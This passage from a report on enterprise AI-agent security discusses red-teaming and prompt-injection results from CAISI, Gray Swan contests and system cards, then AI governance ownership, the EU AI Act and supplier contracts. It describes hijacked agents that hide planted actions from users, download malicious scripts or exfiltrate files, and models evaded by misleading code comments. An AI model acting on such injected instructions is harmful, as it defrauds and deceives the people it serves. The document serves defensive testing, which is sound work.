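Automatic blocking needs limits as well. If the assistant can disable accounts, someone could plant log entries that make a genuine supplier look like an intruder, and the assistant might lock the supplier out. Having each block expire after an hour unless a person confirms it would limit the harm. The assistant should have no power over a few accounts, such as those the security team needs during an emergency.

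The software also has to respond safely when a model gives no usable answer. Some of the most capable models in Cloudflare's test returned refusals or garbled text when a program contained 1,000 or more misleading comments. If the company's software releases any file that a model has not marked as malicious, an attacker can get malware through just by making the model fail. ESET recommends running further checks when a model gives no output, and not allowing any single LLM to declare code safe.

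### Whether attackers need to fool these models

Many security staff would object that criminals have easier options than fooling a security tool's AI. The LiteLLM thieves stole credentials through a software update, and the criminals in the Arup case persuaded an employee to send them money. Check Point Research says that malware authors are conservative and reuse old code that works, and that many clever techniques never spread.

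Cloudflare's results support the objection, since file size reduced detection far more than misleading comments did. Without misleading comments, the models detected 94% of abusive programs smaller than 100 kilobytes but only about 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes. The large programs contained so much ordinary library code that the models missed the few harmful lines, or never received them because the file was too long. Adding 20 misleading comments lowered the detection rate for large programs only to about 12%.

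Cloudflare found that the average detection rate fell from 67% to 53% when misleading comments made up less than 1% of a program. File size may also explain part of this drop. A fixed number of comments is a smaller share of a larger program, so this group probably included many large programs, which the models tended to miss anyway.

The objection is weaker where evasion is easy. Once the researchers had found the Cylance bypass, using it took no skill, and criminals could have added the same text to any of their malware. Planting a sentence in a log takes almost no effort. The groups behind the Mac malware and the Ukrainian script evidently thought a few lines of text were worth including, whether or not they worked. Attackers have disguised malware from antivirus programs for decades, so they will probably adopt tricks against LLMs too if enough companies rely on LLMs and the tricks prove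 reliable.

A company with a limited budget should therefore start with measures that work against both simple and sophisticated attacks. Calling back before making a large payment stops a fraudster with a cloned voice as well as one with a forged email. Blocking unapproved programs stops malware whether or not it could have fooled the detector. Paying specialists to search for subtle weaknesses in a model makes more sense for the vendor, whose detector protects thousands of customers, than for each customer.

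## How can a company tell whether its defences work?

A company can test its defences by red teaming, which means having authorised testers attack its system. At the invoice company, testers would send hostile emails to a copy of the invoice agent and check whether any caused a payment to the wrong account. A cheaper method is to run a fixed list of known attack prompts and report the percentage blocked, but the result usually makes a system look safer than it is.

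Testing against a fixed list of attacks shows what share of them a system blocks, but an attacker needs only one that works. A system that blocks 990 of 1,000 prompts scores 99%, yet anyone who finds one of the other ten can keep sending it. Lists also become less useful over time, because developers train new models to resist attacks that fooled the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's earlier injection tests because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning the scores were too close to perfect to be informative.

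### How attack success rose from 11% to 81%

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much a fixed list can miss. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. They tested the attacks on office tasks they had set aside, so a high score could not come from fitting the text to particular tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings.

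Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its previous version did, so a company that tested only with the fixed list would have thought the upgrade had solved most of the problem. The model is long out of date, and the 81% is a poor guide to current models. But the gap between 11% and 81% is good evidence that a test result can depend heavily on how much work went into the attacks.

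The average can also hide the worst outcomes. CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which often worked, was to download and run a malicious script that could give an attacker a way into the user's computer. Stealing the user's largest files worked less often but would do far more damage than the email. A company should therefore report a separate result for each kind of harm.

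### What repetition does to a small percentage

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the tries were independent and each had probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For 100 tries at 1% each, that is about 63%.

In practice, success rises more slowly than this. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times and measured how the success rate changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports similar measurements by the security company Gray Swan on an older Claude model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a more recent test, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table compares the results with what the formula predicts from the average success rate of a single try.

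| Model | Success per try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

The predictions are too high mainly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in half the scenarios and never in the rest, its average success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after 100. In the Fable 5.1 test, all 200 tries failed in nine scenarios, while an average of about 24 succeeded in each of the other 31.

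Real attackers also learn from their failures or alert the security team, so the formula is mainly a warning that a low success rate per attempt may become a high one over repeated attempts. To estimate the actual rate, testers have to repeat the attacks and count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some doubt about the defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. When *n* independent trials produce no successes, the upper limit of the true success rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, or about 2.3% for 129 trials. This assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks a company will face, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random. The result also applied to Anthropic's own software,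 with its additional safeguards. In September, Anthropic wrote that browser attacks first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, still succeeded against newer models without those safeguards.

### Why an accurate detector can bury its users in false alarms

Suppose a million messages contain ten attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages:

10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10 + 10,000

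For every million emails, the company gets about 10,000 false alarms and ten real attacks, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The invoice company receives 2,000 emails a day, so it would take 500 days to receive a million. Its staff would release about 1,000 genuine emails between one attack and the next, and by then they would probably be releasing them without reading them.

The detector's vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate, and on a test set that is half attacks and half genuine messages, 99 of every 100 alarms would be correct. A buyer should therefore run the detector on its own past emails. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 10 in a million. By the same 3 ÷ *n* rule, confirming a rate that low takes about 300,000 genuine emails without a false alarm, or 150 days of the invoice company's mail.

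A detector with many false alarms can still be worth having if each alarm takes little work to handle. For example, the software could respond to an alarm by blocking the agent from the payment form for that email and leaving the draft to a clerk.

### What people found in a public contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that participants in the Gray Swan contest described earlier usually had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. Most tests lack the second requirement. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and an LLM judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack.

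A hijacked agent can therefore return a normal answer. Testers at the invoice company would have to check the draft payments and the mailbox as well as the agent's answer.

The contest also shows how much a result depends on what the researchers count. Participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. Attacks succeeded in about 3% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, only 0.5% of tries succeeded, yet at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

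The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that wants to switch to a cheaper model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on stronger ones.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger. A stranger emailing a company would seldom have either advantage, so the paper calls its rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent. That claim seems too strong for a determined attacker, because successes rose roughly in line with the number of tries throughout the contest and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale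 Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as valuable because people adapt their attacks to a particular target, as criminals do.

Contests also show that an attack's success depends partly on how it reaches the model. In an earlier contest with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models, attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that users typed in directly, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A tester who only types hostile messages into a chat window may miss the invoice agent's main weakness, which is the email it reads.

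### The figures developers published in 2026

Until recently, buyers had little to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success changed over repeated tries, and that Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving an attack success rate. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing results on Gray Swan's collection of attacks from its contests:

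| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 tries | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 tries | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 tries | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 tries | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 tries | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks, per try | 0.21% |
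| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, 40 coding scenarios, per try | 9.26% |

Fable 5.1 has the table's lowest figure for 15 tries, but Shade still broke it in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. The collection was fixed before the test, while Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can create a "false sense of security". It also says real attackers can rarely practise on the exact scenario or make 200 tries unnoticed.

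The two results for GPT-6 Astra also differ by more than repetition can explain. If each try had a 0.21% chance of success, fifteen independent tries would have about a 3.1% chance of at least one success, well below 8.5%. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red's evaluations for its internal test. A model trained this way may resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces better than it resists other attacks.

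Even the figures for the same collection are only roughly comparable. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on. Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection but kept the filters that block dangerous cyber and biology requests. When those filters intervened, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs. Anthropic does not know exactly which safeguards other companies' models had.

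The collection of attacks also changes. In July, The Decoder reported a figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries, and by September it was 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and begun including answers from the older model, so the higher figure doesn't show that Opus 5 became weaker. Models that contestants have attacked also tend to score worse on the resulting collection, because contestants wrote some of the attacks for those models. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not in the contests.

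Testers can be wrong about the settings they used. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to reason before answering. Definitions of success also differ, even within one study. Nasr and colleagues counted a human's attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, but did not apply that condition to automated attacks.

None of these percentages measures a company's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how often people attack the company and what its agent can do. Published figures are good enough to rule out a model that does far worse than its rivals, but a difference of one or two percentage points between developers is too small to decide a purchase.

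### A test programme for the invoice agent

The invoice company should first define the harm precisely enough for software to check for it. For example, software can check whether the payment system contains a draft payment to an account that is not in the supplier record, but "the agent behaves unsafely" is too vague to check. The company might also test for an email to an outsider that contains another supplier's prices, and for a second payment for the same invoice. Testers then work on a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a payment system that can't release money.

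The testers must be free to change their attacks after each failure. They should have a fixed budget of hours and attempts, and set some invoices aside for the final measurement, as CAISI did with its office tasks. Automated attackers are improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. But people outperformed the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues, so using both is sensible when the possible loss is large.

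Testers should attack the whole system, including its filters, permissions and human approver. In an invented example, testers send 500 hostile emails. The filter lets 400 through, 40 of those fool the model, and the payment system rejects all but five of the resulting drafts. The clerk who approves payments catches three of the five and approves the other two. The model was fooled by 10% of the emails it read, but only 0.4% of the emails sent led to an approved payment.

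Recording every stage shows which control stopped each attack. In this example, the payment system stopped 35 attacks and the clerk stopped three, so a small fault in the payment system's rules could multiply the losses. Testers can also switch off one control at a time. Anthropic did this with its probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 coding scenarios with the probes off and 18 with them on.

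Testers should measure the agent's usefulness as well as its security, because an agent that rejects every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. They should run a few hundred genuine invoices with and without the defences, including awkward ones such as those with part deliveries or missing order numbers. If a new filter stops three more attacks in the test but sends a fifth of genuine invoices back to clerks, the company may prefer to tighten the payment system's checks.

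### Testing again after every change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as when staff paste in the text themselves. If the invoice company's clerks often paste suppliers' emails into an assistant, the upgrade could make them less safe even though the main scores improved.

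A company can save every attack that has worked and rerun them all automatically whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt or a tool. If an old attack starts working again, the company finds out within minutes. A clean result shows only that the old attacks still fail, so testers also need to try new ones after an important change, such as adding a tool that can send data outside the company.

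Suppliers can change a model without the customer doing anything, so the company should stay on a fixed version where its contract allows this. It should also ask the supplier whether another model sometimes answers in that model's place. Fable 5.1 and its older substitute were about equally resistant to Gray Swan's collection of attacks, but that may not hold for invoices. Published figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, about two months after the Fable 5.1 results, with a new system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

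### What a governance committee should ask for

The people who approve an AI system rarely have time to read a full test report, and they can learn very little from a single percentage. They should ask for evidence that lets them judge how hard the testers tried and whether the result applies to the system they are approving.

| Evidence to ask for | Weaker evidence that often takes its place |
|---|---|
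| The number of scenarios in which testers caused each defined harm at least once | One average over trivial and serious attacks |
| How many tries and hours the testers had, and what they knew about the system | "Blocked 99% of attacks", with no account of where the attacks came from |
| Results for the company's own system, with each main control on and off | The developer's figure for the model alone |
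| The share of ordinary tasks completed, and false alarms per day on real messages | Accuracy on a test set that is half attacks |
| The model version, settings and test date, with a list of changes since | A report on a version the company no longer uses |
| The attacks that worked, the repairs, and the results of retesting | A statement that the team has fixed all findings |

If testers report no successful attacks, the defences may be strong or the testers may be weak. To help tell which, the committee can ask the testers to attack a weakened copy of the system first, for example one in which the agent may take account numbers from emails. If they can't get the agent to produce a fraudulent draft in that copy, their failure to break the real system is little evidence that its defences work.

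The committee should also set its limits before it sees the results. At the invoice company, it might accept some wrongly delayed invoices but no drafts to an account outside the supplier records. If the testers then produce even one such draft in 5,000 tries, the company has to repair the system and test it again.

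## Who is responsible for the security of AI?

A committee can reject an AI system that fails its tests only if the company has given the committee that power. In many companies, several executives share it. At the invoice company, the head of accounts asked for the agent, the chief information officer (CIO) runs the software, the purchasing department owns the order data, and the legal department negotiated the contract with the model's supplier. The CISO had no say in some of these decisions but has to deal with any attack.

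In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu writes from experience as security chief at the health company Haleon that AI rarely enters a company through a well-designed approval process. More often, a department asks for something practical, such as a tool to summarise customer feedback, and questions about the data come up later.

In October, TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warned that companies with no clear owner for AI risk could blame their CISOs for incidents the CISOs can't prevent. The experts it cites want CISOs to have authority that matches their accountability. Erwin's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026) applies the same principle to every team that manages risk. Erwin is a CISO at the cloud company Fastly, and CISOs have a stake in this argument.

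*The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business* (Hale, 2026) reports that CIOs are taking the blame for AI incidents. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that studies gave a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

The CISO's power to delay a launch, remove a permission and get money for a repair is a better guide to responsibility than the CISO's title. If the head of accounts can overrule the CISO on all three, the head of accounts should sign for the remaining risk. Executive-level titles are now the most common rank for security leaders, according to IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent Than Ever* (2026), but a title doesn't let anyone veto software that another department buys.

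### How far policies have run ahead of controls

*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) describes security teams as "responsible for decisions they didn't make" because companies deployed AI before writing rules for it. IANS, which sells research and advice to security teams, surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 with the recruitment firm Artico Search. Two thirds of the CISOs' organisations had a separate AI policy, and 61% were following NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

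Far fewer had the controls to enforce a policy. 31% logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection, and 15% filtered the model's output. About 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% did not consider such testing a priority at the time. A CISO can write a policy alone, but needs the cooperation of whoever runs the invoice agent to add a control to it.

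Some systems never reach the security team. According to a figure cited by ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, only 14.4% of enterprises get full security and IT approval before they deploy AI agents. ISACA does not describe the sample, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

### Who owns AI governance, according to surveys

Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a larger survey by IANS and Artico, in which 514 CISOs named the executive with primary accountability for AI governance. The answers depended on the company's size:

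| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owner | Share where the CISO is the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | CIO (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

In each size group, 15% to 19% of respondents said no single executive was accountable. The 7% in the last row represents only about five people, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. The drop from 26% to 11% is based on much larger groups.

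Large companies often separate AI security from AI governance. Among those with revenue of at least $10 billion, 65% had a head of AI security, though most of these people also had another leadership job. Boards were less involved, with only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others having a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 and got different results. It published them with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Privacy teams and legal teams each had primary responsibility in 22% of organisations, followed by IT (17%), data governance (10%), and ethics and compliance (6%). Security teams had primary responsibility in 5%.

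In another survey, by the AI security company Acuvity, CIOs led AI security in 29% of companies, chief data officers in 17%, infrastructure teams in 15% and CISOs in 14.5%, according to Security Magazine. The low figure for CISOs is surprising because they usually lead the other branches of security.

The survey results differ partly because the questions and the respondents' professions differ. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", and said that companies have no consistent model yet. People also know their own department's work best. If a company's CISO and CIO would each name the other as the owner, a survey of only one of them will record an owner even though the company has none.

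### How security staff and model builders see each other

Researchers noticed gaps between the two groups before companies had agents. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people who built or defended machine-learning systems at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure those systems. Some expected their software library or cloud service to be secure already.

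Three years later, Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why they did not defend their models against attack. One interviewee's answer became the paper's title, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*. The interviewees' employers gave them little reason to work on defences, their targets favoured other work, and they could not judge how large the risk was.

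ISACA, a professional association, described a similar gap in 2026. In its judgement, AI developers and security teams often have little contact, so nobody takes responsibility for checking where training data came from or whether AI software components are safe. ISACA does not estimate how many companies have this problem.

The cloud company AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months, and they described a conflict between the pace of AI projects and the time that reviews take. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some organisations still use reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The AWS report concludes that policy is then "pushing it underground". AWS benefits when customers adopt its AI services faster, but the explanation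 is plausible, and it may also explain why a security team might see so few of a company's agents.

Executives may not know what engineers and reviewers expect of each other. Researchers could learn more by interviewing engineers and reviewers separately about the same system. At the invoice company, if the agent's developer and a security analyst each said the other checks whether text in an email can change a payment, the company would have found a gap before an attacker did.

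### Four ways to assign the job

Putting the CISO in charge gives the job to someone who already investigates attacks and runs many of the controls. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that security leaders combine technical knowledge, experience with risk and a view across departments. IANS sells its services to CISOs, so it has a reason to favour them. Microsoft gives its CISO's team responsibility only for the security of AI. In 2025 it had a deputy CISO for AI, Yonatan Zunger, while a separate Office of Responsible AI set its wider rules for AI.

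Making the CISO responsible for AI security typically fails when the CISO doesn't control the systems. It can also make a company too cautious. A CISO who approves a useful agent gets little credit for the hours it saves but may be fired if criminals exploit it. Employees whose requests are repeatedly refused may turn to shadow AI, meaning tools the company hasn't approved.

A chief AI or data officer can build controls into a system from the start, because their staff choose the models and prepare the data. At the Brazilian bank Bradesco, chief data officer Rafael Cavalcanti also directs data and AI. Cavalcanti built a decision tree that sorts projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls, as Markovic explains.

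Teams can get an answer from such a tree quickly, but the quality of the answer depends on the questions. None of the three questions Markovic lists covers whether strangers can write text that the model will read. The invoice agent could look fairly safe by those questions, since a clerk approves its drafts and most of its data concerns companies. An officer whose success depends on how many AI projects go live also has little incentive to add a question that would delay them.

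At Mastercard, a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects and sends any that may be high-risk to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. This arrangement brings together people who each know part of the risk, and routine projects don't have to wait for a meeting of executives.

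Cybersecurity is outside the expertise of Mastercard's core team, so the team brings in security experts when it needs them. It therefore has to recognise a possible attack before it can ask for help. A more common problem with committees is that members approve a system together and nobody feels responsible for it afterwards. Deloitte argues that no single function can manage all AI risks, but that sharing responsibility "shouldn't mean ambiguous accountability".

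The remaining option is to let each business unit own the risk of its AI under central rules. The head of accounts, for example, could own the risk of an agent that handles invoices, because they know how invoices work, benefit from the agent and can change the process around it. Schellman, a company that audits security and AI governance, points out in its *New Report* (2026) that companies already spread accountability for financial controls, privacy and physical security across several functions. IBM comes close to the business-unit arrangement. Compliance specialists in its business units help manage assessments and controls for new AI systems, while a central office for privacy and responsible technology runs the overall programme and an ethics board sets policy.

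A business unit may accept a risk that could harm the rest of the company. The invoice agent saves the accounts department time, but if attackers steal its credentials and use them to reach the payroll system, the breach affects the whole company. Small units may also lack anyone who can assess an attack. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS has addressed the shortage of expertise by training a "data steward" in each area of the business and letting any employee join the group that tests its AI systems.

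Most companies will combine these arrangements, as IBM and Mastercard do. For the invoice agent, a sensible combination would make the head of accounts answerable for its use and let the CISO block a launch or switch it off, with the committee settling disputes between them. One person must be able to stop the agent without calling a meeting. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026).

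### Whether any arrangement leads to fewer incidents

None of these surveys links any way of dividing responsibility to fewer incidents. They measure people's confidence, which may have little to do with how often attackers succeed.

In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the IAPP and Credo AI recommend that privacy or ethics and compliance teams lead AI governance, because organisations where they led were more confident of complying with the EU's AI Act. Where ethics and compliance led, 74% were confident, compared with 67% where privacy led, 36% where IT led and 52% overall. But ethics and compliance led in only 6% of organisations, so the 74% describes about 40 respondents at most. Those organisations also had about 43,000 employees on average, compared with 25,000 overall, and could afford more lawyers. Most of the Act's duties had not yet begun to apply when people answered, so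 nobody could check whether the confidence was justified.

The survey of 113 CISOs has a similar limitation. *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership's AI Risk Understanding* (Naidu, 2026) found that 74% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81% versus 50%). Clear ownership may make a company safer, or it may only make the CISO's job more pleasant. Well-run companies may also have both clear ownership and good controls without one causing the other.

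CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. The difference is large, but the same person judged both the programme and the risk. Nick Kakolowski of IANS told IT Brief New Zealand that organisations' views of their present risk hardly predicted their confidence about the future.

Counting incidents would require a much larger study. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly incident rates under two arrangements, the number of companies needed in each group, by the usual statistical standards, is about

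*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to distinguish an incident rate of 10% from one of 5%. The IANS survey included roughly 16 very large companies where a chief AI officer was in charge and five where the CISO was. Researchers would also need a single definition of an incident and a way to allow for differences in monitoring.

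Until somebody does such a study, a company has to choose on practical grounds. An arrangement that suits its existing staff and gives every system an owner is probably better than one copied from a much larger company.

### What the law assigns

The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies but mostly leaves each company to decide which executive carries them out. Its security requirements are strictest for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and deciding who gets credit, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The list does not cover an agent that only matches suppliers' invoices with orders, but it does cover a tool that ranks job applicants. That is one reason the recruitment company Randstad runs AI governance from its legal and data protection department, as *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes.

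Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must cover poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so companies need technical standards to determine what is enough.

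The provider must build in this protection. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system at work, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant. If the invoice company bought a tool to rank applicants, the supplier would have to protect the model against poisoning, and the invoice company would have to choose a trained person to supervise the tool's use.

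A deployer can unintentionally become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, changing one substantially, or giving another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the HR department at the invoice company adapted the invoice agent to rank CVs, the company would take on the provider's security duties, including those in Article 15, so somebody in the company has to notice the change of purpose.

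These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A company that signs a three-year contract for a system now will still be using it when the duties begin, so before signing it should decide who will meet them.

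Some financial regulators go further and hold specific people accountable. The New York State Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other firms it regulates to appoint a CISO, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The board must oversee cybersecurity and confirm that managers have provided enough resources. Each year, the CISO and the highest-ranking executive sign either a statement that the firm materially complied with the rules or an admission that it did not.

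In October 2024 the department explained in a letter how these rules apply to AI. It added no new requirements but said that a firm's risk assessment should cover its own use of AI, its suppliers' use and any weaknesses in AI applications. The joint signature partly answers the complaint about scapegoats, because a chief executive who has signed the statement can't easily claim that AI security was solely the CISO's responsibility, but it doesn't give the CISO power to stop a particular agent.

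### What the supplier's contract assigns

A company and its AI supplier each control part of the system, and the division depends on how the company gets the model:

| Part of the system | Ready-made assistant | Model rented through an interface | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and the model's resistance to attack | Supplier | Supplier | Original developer, usually with no promise to fix anything |
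| Servers and software updates | Supplier | Supplier for the model, company for its own application | Company |
| Filters on input and output | Mostly supplier | Both | Company |
| Which files the model may search | Company, using the supplier's settings | Company | Company |
| Tools, accounts and spending limits | Company, within what the product allows | Company | Company |

The EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks described earlier exploited the supplier's part of a ready-made assistant. Customers had to wait for Microsoft to repair its software, but they controlled which files each employee could open, and so how much an attacker could steal.

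TELUS took over some of this control to protect the data its employees enter. It runs suppliers' models on a platform it manages and reinforces this protection through agreements with the suppliers, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. A company that does this also takes on more security work, which may be too much for a small company.

Many companies do not put in writing how they and their AI suppliers divide responsibility. Cisco (2026), which sells network and security products, surveyed more than 5,200 IT and security professionals with privacy duties. According to Captain Compliance's *Cisco 2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study*, 81% said their generative AI suppliers were open about how they handle data, but only 55% required contract terms on data ownership, responsibility and liability. A supplier that is open about its practices can still change them unless the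 contract prevents it.

Liability terms often leave most of the loss with the customer. Business software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes at the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the invoice company pays €40,000 a year for its agent, and a flaw in the supplier's software leads to a fraudulent payment of €300,000. Under such a cap, the company could recover at most €40,000, even if it proved the supplier was at fault. It would probably also have to show that its own settings hadn't caused the loss, which is difficult if the agent had more permissions than it needed.

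A small customer can rarely negotiate a higher cap, but it may get terms that help it prevent or investigate an attack. For the invoice agent, the most useful would be:

- prompt warning of security flaws and of changes to the model or its tools
- permission to attack a test copy, since many suppliers' terms forbid unauthorised testing
- access after an incident to the supplier's logs, which may hold the only record of it
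- a list of the other companies that process the data, with the same duties for each of them

The AI Act will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers will need written agreements with the companies that supply their models, tools and other components, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. The requirement doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models, so a company that builds on an open-source library may have no supplier bound by such an agreement.

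The legal department usually negotiates the contract, but the security team needs the warnings and logs. If the supplier sends a warning about a flaw to the purchasing manager who signed the order three years ago instead of the security team, the agent stays unprotected even though the company received the warning it paid for.

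## How do security, data and AI governance teams work together on one system?

Each team depends on the others' work. At the invoice company, the security team can't judge how much harm a leak would do until data governance has classified the supplier records. AI governance then needs security's test results to judge whether the agent is acceptable. The teams therefore have to work in a set order and record their decisions in a form the next team can use.

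The table shows one way to divide the work, assuming the head of accounts is accountable for the agent's use and the CISO can block or stop it.

| Step | Who decides | Who advises | Record that passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | AI governance | Head of accounts, purchasing | System number, purpose and accountable person |
| Risk level | AI governance | Security, legal | Risk level and the answers behind it |
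| Data classification | Data governance, with each data owner | Security | Data sets, labels and permitted uses |
| Threat model | Security | Developer, accounts clerks, data governance | Ranked list of attacks and the harm from each |
| Choice of controls | Security | Developer, head of accounts, data governance | List of controls, each with a person who maintains it |
| Testing | Security, using limits the AI governance committee set beforehand | Developer, accounts clerks | Test report and the attacks that worked |
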